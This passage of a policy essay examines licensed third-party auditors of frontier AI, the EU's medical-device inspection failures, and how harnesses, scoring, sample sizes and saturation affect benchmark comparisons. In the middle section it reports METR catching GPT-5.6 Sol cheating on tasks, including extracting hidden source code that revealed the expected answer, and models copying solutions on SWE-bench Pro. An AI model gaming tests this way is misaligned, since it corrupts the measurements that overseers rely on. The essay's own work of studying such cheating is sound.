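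Without the 2025 presumption, a developer has less to gain from hiring an IVO. It might still hire one to reassure customers, or because the Illinois law requires it to hire an auditor and a California designation would help show that the auditor is competent. But a developer with something to hide can choose not to hire one. The California law also gives IVOs no right of access to a developer's models or records, so access depends on the contract.

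The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls SB 813's framework "voluntary" and "flexible", and gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The June version of the bill depended on AB 1405, a companion proposal to create a state register of AI auditors, but the final law does not.

Other states have gone less far or taken different approaches. TechNet's letter to the Assembly committee mentions an IVO bill in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5, which the governor has since signed.

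### The federal draft

In June 2026, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have given the federal government much more control over the methods. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would license and oversee IVOs.

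The text is in the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026). An applicant would submit a plan that explains:

- how it would assess whether a developer's safety framework, governance and safeguards keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level;
- how it would verify that the developer complies with the law;
- how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them;
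- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change.

The head of CAISI could grant a licence only after finding that every part of the plan was adequate for each category of catastrophic risk. Panels of experts in particular risks would advise on granting and revoking licences. So CAISI would have to approve the auditors and their methods, and the California law does not clearly require approval of the methods.

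The draft would also fill the main gap in the Illinois audit, because the IVO would judge whether the developer's framework was good enough, not just whether the developer had followed it. Every large frontier developer would have to hire an IVO within a year of the law's passage and twice a year after that. An IVO that learned something that invalidated an earlier finding would have to report it within seven days. Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO would have to describe any material limits in its report.

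CAISI would set minimum requirements for audits by regulation, which would limit IVOs' freedom within their plans. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the Secretary of Commerce could also issue rules that set "minimum quality standards". The draft applies these standards to the reports that developers must publish or submit, and it lets the Secretary issue rules on thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk. That power would expire after three years. Auditors would therefore propose methods subject to a regulator's minimum requirements, and a regulator who used these powers fully could leave them little to decide.

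*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece from Fathom in the Washington Examiner, compares independent verification to a crash test, which tests the product instead of the company's promises. But official crash tests are useful to buyers because every car goes through the same collision at the same speed. If each testing company could propose its own collision, the government would have to work out which ones were equally severe.

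### Losing a licence, and immunity from lawsuits

The June draft would require CAISI to revoke a licence if new technology made an IVO's methods obsolete. This is meant to stop a method from staying in use merely because officials once approved it. Trahan's office argues that IVOs are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" because they are private. But if the agency is slower than the auditors it supervises, it may also be slow to notice when one of them is using obsolete methods. The expert panels could help, as could rival IVOs, which would have a commercial reason to point out each other's outdated tests.

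CAISI would also have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of risk mitigation. Read literally, this rule could punish an IVO that worked carefully but missed something nobody could have found. It would discourage leniency, but it might also discourage IVOs from auditing the developers of the most capable models, which most need a good audit.

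The draft's official *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, adds that IVOs would be "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited". This would ease the fear of liability that might otherwise deter auditors. The draft addresses catastrophes, and a small nonprofit could not pay even a tiny share of $1 billion in damages.

However, immunity would prevent people injured by a model from suing the auditor, and they have the strongest reason to expose a careless audit. The main penalty for bad work would then be the loss of a licence, imposed by the same agency that had approved the auditor's methods. Officials might hesitate to admit their mistake. A narrower immunity that excluded gross negligence or capped damages would protect careful auditors while still allowing people outside the agency to challenge bad ones.

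### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills and put the audit provisions in another, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the changes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, rather than CAISI, would license IVOs. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers in the tier below would still need a yearly compliance audit. Congress's own auditors would report every year on the IVO market and on whether IVOs remained independent of the AI industry.

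The bill requires IVOs to check whether risk mitigation ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk". This is a poor target for a regulatory market because nobody can measure it directly. Two IVOs could run the same test, agree on the chance of a disaster and still reach opposite conclusions because one expected the model to contribute more to medicine. How much risk to accept in return for such benefits is a political question, and the arrangement is supposed to leave political questions to the government. The Under Secretary could make the target more precise by rule, but the bill would be stronger if Congress did so itself.

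The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026. Obernolte had told Saxena that he hoped for a hearing in November (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would expand independent verification and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She may have more support in the new Congress because Democrats won both houses in November, but the current bill lapses when that Congress convenes in January, and someone will have to reintroduce it.

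The July bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as third-party auditing. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the revised version Trahan outlined would keep in force state laws that protect the public more than the federal one. SB 813 would probably be allowed under either version, because it places no obligations on developers.

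### Europe's notified bodies

Europe has used approved private inspectors for medical devices since the 1990s. Before a company can sell a device of any significant risk in the EU, it must get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by a member state to assess products. The law states what the device must achieve, such as not endangering patients. The manufacturer pays the notified body and can choose which one to use, much as companies could choose in Hadfield and Clark's market.

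This system failed badly with the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP had a certificate for breast implants containing a medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial silicone that nobody had approved for medical use. As many as 400,000 women around the world may have received PIP implants. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

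PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certification company. Under the EU directive then in force, it had to examine the implant's design documents, assess the manufacturer's quality system and inspect the factory periodically. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited eight times and announced every visit in advance, but it never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. Mas later told police that he had ordered his staff to hide the evidence of the unapproved gel before such visits.

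Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received PIP implants, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. For example, if a factory makes 100,000 implants a year and each holds 300 millilitres of gel, it needs 30,000 litres. If it has bought only 5,000 litres of the approved gel, most of the implants must contain something else.

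In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that the directive gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have followed the standard procedure and still missed the fraud. The ruling did not settle whether TÜV Rheinland had done its job properly, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent.

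The approved method depended on a manufacturer's documents accurately describing what it made. It was adequate for finding honest mistakes but almost useless against deliberate deception. The duty to investigate further helped little, because a company that hides its fraud also hides the evidence that would trigger the duty.

Competition between notified bodies also caused trouble. In 2012, undercover reporters for the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant with the same flaws as one already recalled. They found a notified body in Slovakia that was willing to certify it. A certificate from any notified body was valid throughout the EU, so the weakest one could undermine the standards of all the others.

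### How the rules changed

The European Commission responded in 2013 by tightening its supervision of notified bodies and recommending that they conduct unannounced audits. It also advised them to compare the quantity of important raw materials with the number of finished products, which was essentially the check Schmitt had described.

The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in force for most purposes since May 2021, made the system stricter. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year, make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, and test samples from the factory or the market. Generally, nobody may lead audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. Teams that include experts from the Commission and other member states now help to assess the notified bodies, so a lenient country can no longer approve one alone. The Commission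 can also adopt common technical specifications where existing standards are inadequate.

The EU kept private inspectors after the PIP scandal but left less of the method to them. The new rules specify the checks that a dishonest company would most like to avoid, though they still do not prescribe a laboratory test for every device.

An AI licensing agency could do the same from the start. It could let IVOs design their own tests of dangerous abilities, but require every plan to include some unannounced checks and a comparison of the developer's computing records with the training runs it has declared. The June draft gives IVOs access on request, while the FRONTIER Act provides for access "at any time", which would make unannounced checks easier. An IVO would also need to confirm that the model it tested was the one the developer was using.

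Europe's reforms left manufacturers facing long waits for certificates. Only about 20 notified bodies had qualified under the new regulation when it took effect, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. In 2023 the EU gave many existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because withdrawing them would have caused shortages in hospitals.

Frontier AI has far fewer qualified auditors. If an agency licensed three and then found that one used obsolete methods, revoking the licence could leave that auditor's clients unable to meet a legal duty to hire an auditor. The agency would be under pressure to overlook the problem. The agency could act early more easily if the law let it suspend approval for a single method, such as an outdated test of biological risk, while the auditor continued its other work.

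## Do common methods make audit results comparable?

If a government approves several auditors and each uses its own methods, a developer could pass one auditor's test and fail another's. Supporters of common methods expect them to prevent this by making any two results comparable. How closely the methods must match depends on what readers want to compare.

Some readers want to know whether a model has reached a threshold, such as doubling a novice's chance of success at a dangerous laboratory task. Two auditors can use different tests for this if both tests estimate the same quantity. Each auditor has to report its method in full so that others can judge whether the test measured the right quantity. If the threshold is defined as a score on a particular test, however, both auditors have to use that test, because the same score means little on any other.

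Comparing one model with another is more demanding. The tasks, scoring and computing budget should be identical, or differences in the results may come from the tests rather than the models. EvalEval, a coalition of researchers who study AI evaluation, warns policymakers that the claim "Model A beats Model B" is often invalid when the set-ups differed.

Comparing audit results from one year to the next also requires the same test or, failing that, a model that has been run on both the old and new tests. If that model scores 40% on the old test and 60% on the new one, the new test is about 20 points easier for it, and readers can avoid mistaking that difference for progress.

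Auditors have to run the same test on the same model before anyone can tell whether one of them is careless or lenient. But a second auditor can better check whether the first one's conclusion is sound by using a different method, provided that both report what they did.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence. The games have no instructions, so a player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. The test measures whether a model completes a level and how efficiently it uses its actions.

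In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

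ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is still 36 points when both are at maximum effort. Effort affected scores a lot with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. An auditor who specified the games and the scoring but not the harness would have omitted the choice that affected the results most.

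According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the tools its developer built for it. An auditor ranking models would want the Standard harness, but one looking for a dangerous ability would want the Provider Adapter or something stronger, because a capable attacker would use the best tools available.

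Many readers confused the two kinds of score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. The apparent improvement was 92.1 points, but it was 54.9 when both models used the Standard harness. The other 37.2 came from switching harnesses. Readers could work this out only because ARC Prize had tested Astra on both harnesses. It plans to keep publishing both kinds of score with clear labels, so readers can follow either series from year to year.

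### Three ways to score cheating

Scoring can change a result as much as the harness does. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a person would need. A ten-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can run for ten hours, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

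METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

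When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond the range where METR considers its tasks reliable. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, but the interval widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because several informative long tasks were left with no data. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

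Counting a shortcut as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempt assumes that the remaining tasks are a fair sample, which is doubtful if the model cheats most on the hardest ones. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If cheating counted as success, Sol might rank ahead of both, but a fair ranking would require METR to rescore the other two models the same way.

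METR could apply all three rules to the same set of runs, and so could anyone else with complete records. But nobody can tell from the records of a Standard harness run how Astra would have done with the Provider Adapter without running the games again. Full reporting can make up for many differences in scoring and analysis, but the harness, elicitation, participants and comparison group have to match from the start. Even the amount of cheating may depend on the set-up, since METR believes that prompts and task wording can affect it.

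Despite the uncertainty, METR judged that Sol fell short of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework, relying partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. A rough measurement can be enough when a model is far from the threshold, but it would not be enough to rank Sol against a close rival.

### How many runs a comparison needs

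The same test can also give different results by chance. UK AISI built a simulated attack on a corporate network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder.

The later version looks twice as good. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, shows how easily this could be luck. Suppose the two versions were equally able and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 runs. The chance that exactly k of the nine belonged to the earlier version would be:

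C(9, k) × C(11, 10 − k) ÷ C(20, 10)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Adding the results for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 gives about 0.185. A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.37. More than a third of the time, two equally able versions would differ by at least this much. Ten runs of each version therefore don't show whether the later one is better.

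The later version would have needed 9 successes out of 10 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the success rates had stayed at 30% and 60%, 20 runs of each version would have given a p-value of about 0.11, and 30 runs of each about 0.037.

An auditor planning a test should not stop at 30, however, because the observed rates may be closer together than the true ones. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version will produce a significant result only about 12% of the time. To raise that to 80%, a common formula gives the number of runs of each version:

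[1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² ÷ (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

In the formula, 0.45 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detecting the difference. A correction suited to Fisher's test raises the answer to about 49. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more runs. For true rates of 30% and 40%, the same formula gives about 356 runs of each version.

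That would be expensive, because a single run can use tens of millions of tokens. Counting completed steps would give more information per run, since a model that stops at step 31 has done much better than one that stops at step 2. But an auditor could not treat the 320 steps in ten runs as 320 separate trials, because a model that gets stuck early never reaches the later steps.

Fewer runs may be enough to test whether a model meets a threshold, such as being able to complete the attack at all, because a single success shows that it can. Failures are less informative, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.75^10). Even if every developer took the same test, a ranking based on only ten runs could depend largely on luck, so a common method has to specify the number of runs as well as the tasks.

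### What reports leave out

Some audit results can be compared without identical tests if they are fully reported, but few reports come close to that standard. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked whether evaluation reports on frontier systems gave the context readers need to interpret them. The first version of the study covered 20 reports from developers and outside testers, and a later version covers 24.

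Of the first 20 reports, only 7 specified the testers' resources, such as model access, computing power and time. Only 3 gave details of the testers' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details were mostly about people hired to provide a human comparison. No report stated what would make its findings out of date, such as further training of the model. Practice also varied within a single company, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44 on a scale from 0 to 2.

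Staufer and colleagues graded the completeness of the reports, not the quality of the tests, so a report with a low score may describe good work. But a reader who doesn't know what access the testers had can't tell whether a reassuring result reflects a safe model or a weak test. Of the 21 governance frameworks that the researchers examined, including laws and company policies, only 2 required or recommended that reports disclose the auditors' access and resources.

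Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found similar gaps in a collection of about 100,000 published results. In 96.5% of cases, the source omitted at least one setting that another tester would need to rerun the test. The most common omissions were the limit on the length of the model's output and the "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported on, the developers gave none of the basic settings and the outsiders gave about 17% of them.

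For 98.2% of pairings of a model and a benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. These gaps do not prove that the methods differed, because the researchers applied the same cut-off to every benchmark and did not allow for chance. The share with such gaps was only 7.2% among all pairings with more than one reporting party, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results are counted.

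Developers' broader claims are also hard to check. *From Claim to Check* examines 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and finds that outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims from the information released with them. Incomplete test descriptions were one of the main reasons.

A common reporting template would restrict auditors much less than a common test. Staufer and colleagues propose one for audits in general, and STREAM is a narrower reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM, partly to identify which of its recommendations are hard to follow. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes its assurance levels to make the rigour of an audit "legible and comparable".

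A report template can't make two different measurements equivalent, as the EU's audits of online platforms illustrate. But a reader of two complete reports could at least see where the measurements differed.

### When governments ran the same tests

In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean government AI institutes announced the results of a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when it was supposed to answer from a given text. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results, as could the techniques used to make the model run more efficiently, so two auditors who run the same benchmark on the same model may get different scores.

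In a later exercise, institutes from several countries tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, using both human graders and an AI model to judge the answers. The grades did not always agree, and translating the questions faithfully would not have removed that source of variation. The institutes advised keeping people involved in the grading.

These exercises show how institutes can align their methods, but they are a poor guide to how much commercial auditors would disagree, because the institutes cooperated on the design and no developer was paying them for the results.

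### When the common test is wrong

Even perfect agreement would not show that a test measures the right thing. A simple way to see the problem is to split a score into three parts:

measured score = true ability + error from the method + chance

If a common test harness lowers every model's score by 10 percentage points, the ranking is still right because the differences between scores don't change. But the same error can make a dangerous model appear safe when its score is compared with a threshold. If the danger threshold is 50%, a model that should score 55% will score about 45%. A common test is therefore most helpful for ranking models, but the decision to release a model usually depends on a threshold.

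Rankings can also be wrong, because a harness may not affect every model equally. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the official harness underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's own harness retained the model's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With it, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved more than the first. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its claim that these features matter a great deal.

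If a law had required the Standard harness, every developer would have taken the same test, but officials would have seriously underestimated what Astra could do with better tools. New York City's formula for auditing hiring software can mislead similarly. An auditor free to try another method may expose such an error.

Supporters of common methods can reply that a shared mistake is easier to find and correct. OpenAI could identify the two missing settings because ARC Prize uses a fixed procedure that anyone can examine. If ten auditors had each used a private harness, a developer might have seen ten different scores without knowing which harness was flawed. Letting a developer supply the harness also gives the developer some influence over its own result.

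This reply is convincing only if someone checks the common test against other methods. Audits could reasonably follow ARC Prize's practice of reporting two scores. One test could hold conditions constant so that readers can compare developers. In a second, the auditor could use whatever methods it thinks will bring out the model's full ability, then judge from the result whether the model had crossed a threshold.

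### Testing one model blind

The best evidence on how much common methods help would come from several auditors testing the same model independently. Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues published a similar experiment in data analysis in 2018, in which 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams had the same question and data, so they disagreed because they chose different analyses. Auditors who also collect their own data could disagree because of how they collect it as well.

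Researchers could run an experiment in which eight audit teams get the same version of a model, the same access and the same amount of time. Four teams would follow a common protocol and four would choose their own methods. The researchers would first train the model to have a hidden ability or fault, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did with a hidden objective, so that they could check the teams' conclusions against a known answer.

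If the four teams using the common protocol disagreed, the protocol would need more detail or more runs. If they agreed but all missed the hidden ability, the protocol would give consistent but wrong results, and a success by any of the other four teams would be strong evidence for letting auditors use different methods. The organisers could then ask a separate panel to explain the differences between all eight reports. If the panel could do so from the reports alone, there would be less reason to require identical tests.

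The organisers would have to repeat the experiment with several models and several kinds of hidden ability, because a method might suit any one case by chance. OpenAI's four outside assessors could try a smaller version without a planted ability, which would show how often they disagreed but not who was right. OpenAI would have to give all four the same access and keep their findings separate until they had finished.

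## Can laws and regulators keep test methods up to date?

A common protocol that did well in such an experiment would eventually stop doing well, because models improve and people find mistakes in tests. A law or regulation that names a test therefore has to be changed at least as often as the test needs replacing. Some leading AI tests have recently stopped being useful in little more than a year.

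### The life of FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch released the first three tiers in November 2024, when the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao thought AI might take several years to solve the hardest. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on each. The best score at the launch was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

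The math test FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was now so easy that it could not distinguish between the best models, according to the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 83%, but part of that jump may have come from corrections Epoch had made to the test in the meantime.

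After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected, Epoch AI used two AI models to look for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. In June 2026 it released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If all 19 faulty problems had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original Tier 4. A law that required extra safeguards at a score of 70% would then never have required them, however capable the models became.

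OpenAI funded FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, so there was no sign that the access gave it an unfair advantage. The access also let OpenAI, which had a reason to look for mistakes in the problems, find them. A regulator that keeps its questions secret would have to pay independent experts to check them in confidence.

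Epoch could correct Tier 4 without anyone's permission, yet the corrected version appeared 11 months after the original and lasted only three months. Auditors and regulators would face the same difficulty, because writing hard questions and checking the answers take time under any laws.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quickly provided a replacement test of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved 3% and four other models solved none. Nobody has to write an answer key for such a test, and no answers can leak in advance, but few dangerous abilities can be checked as mechanically as a proof. A score of 3% on the new test also cannot be compared with 97.6% on the old one, so a regulator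 that switched tests would have to set a new pass mark.

### Two coding tests

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source software and runs hidden tests on its solutions. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and keeping 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

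OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found serious faults in 59.4%. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

The 59.4% applies only to a set of problems OpenAI picked out because models often failed them. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If none of those could be solved honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so progress appeared to be slowing partly because there was little left to gain.

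Another fault inflated the scores. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks, evidently because this material was in its training data. Nobody knew whether this error was larger than the one that lowered scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review identified 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, and a separate review by engineers identified 34.1%.

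If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3% must have earned at least 10 points of its score on broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete solution would pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

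OpenAI sells the models being tested, so it has an interest in which tests people trust. Its findings are still fairly credible, because it created SWE-bench Verified and had to admit that its own models had seen some of the answers. If a legislature had asked for expert advice in February 2026 and written SWE-bench Pro into a bill, the expert would have withdrawn that advice about five months later.

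### How long the rules take

The Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, the state's audit law, on 27 May 2026 (Capitol News Illinois, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*), and the governor signed it on 6 July. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to hire an auditor until 1 January 2028, 19 months after the vote. If a test published on the day of the vote lasted as long as Tier 4 did, it would be saturated by late July 2027, five months before that duty begins.

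Trade groups such as NetChoice called the audit requirement premature because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or accepted safety standards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the requirement doesn't start until 2028, which leaves time to develop them. This reply is reasonable for a law that names no test, because auditors can use whatever methods exist by then, but it would be much weaker for a law that fixed the method in 2026.

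California will take longer. Lawmakers began work on SB 813 in 2025, but the state agency has until January 2028 to write its criteria for approving auditors. The scheme is voluntary, so it has no date for a first required audit.

European standards have also been slow. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by the end of April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Those standards concern uses such as hiring software rather than frontier models, but the delay shows how long committees can take to agree. The Code of Practice for frontier developers took less than a year to draft, although it too was about two months late. It was probably quicker in part because it let companies choose the tests.

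### What could change in 19 months

The length of task that models can complete, which METR reports as a time horizon, has been growing exponentially. METR's original estimate was that it doubles about every seven months, and recent estimates are closer to four. If the doubling time is d months, the growth over 19 months is:

2^(19 ÷ d)

With d = 4, tasks become about 27 times as long. With d = 7, they become about 6.6 times as long.

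Suppose a test written in May 2026 had tasks that the best model then completed half the time. The best model of January 2028 would complete about 96% of them at the faster pace and 87% at the slower one, so the test would be close to saturated either way. These figures use the curve that METR fits to its results, with the steepness k set to 1 for simplicity.

The author could try to prevent this by making the tasks harder. If METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol is the starting point, an equally difficult test for the best model of January 2028 would need tasks of about 300 hours (more than seven working weeks) at the faster pace, or 74 hours at the slower pace. The 11.3-hour estimate is also uncertain. And it would be expensive to pay skilled people to spend seven weeks on each task to find out how long it takes.

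These figures mostly describe software tasks and depend on the trend continuing, so they do not mean that models will be 27 times as dangerous. Abilities that depend on laboratory work may change at a different pace. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, models that did well on written tests had no clear effect on novices' success at the core laboratory tasks.

Some tests written in 2026 may remain useful long after their results are out of date. Researchers could repeat the biology trial on new models in 2028 with the same tasks and comparison group. They would probably need to train the participants better, but most of the design would still make sense.

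A saturated test can still show whether a model has reached a fixed threshold. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that can complete a particular simulated cyberattack. If every model could complete it by 2028, every developer would need the safeguards, and that would be the right result if lawmakers had chosen the threshold well. But the test would no longer help officials decide which models needed stronger safeguards still. It could also wrongly clear a model if the law required testers to use an obsolete harness.

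The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, is more optimistic about tests of national security risks. In the staffing estimate in its plan for the US government's AI testing center, it assumes that these tests, once built, "can run for many years before needing major updates", but it gives no evidence for this. The assumption may be right for equipment and software that testers can reuse with new tasks. But in the same plan, the institute warns that testers must experiment to find the set-up that brings out a model's full ability. Testers have to repeat that work as models change.

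### Who could revise the tests

CAISI, the federal center that would have licensed auditors under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, has very little money for this work. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress, puts CAISI's share of the 2026 budget at $10 million. The Institute for Progress counts part of a federal loan as well and puts the total at about $15 million. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people even if the center spent it on nothing else.

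The administration's 2027 budget request would raise the center's funding from $11 million to $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). The Institute for Progress estimates that $26 million would pay for basic evaluations, and that the center would need $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. The $84 million would include $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field.

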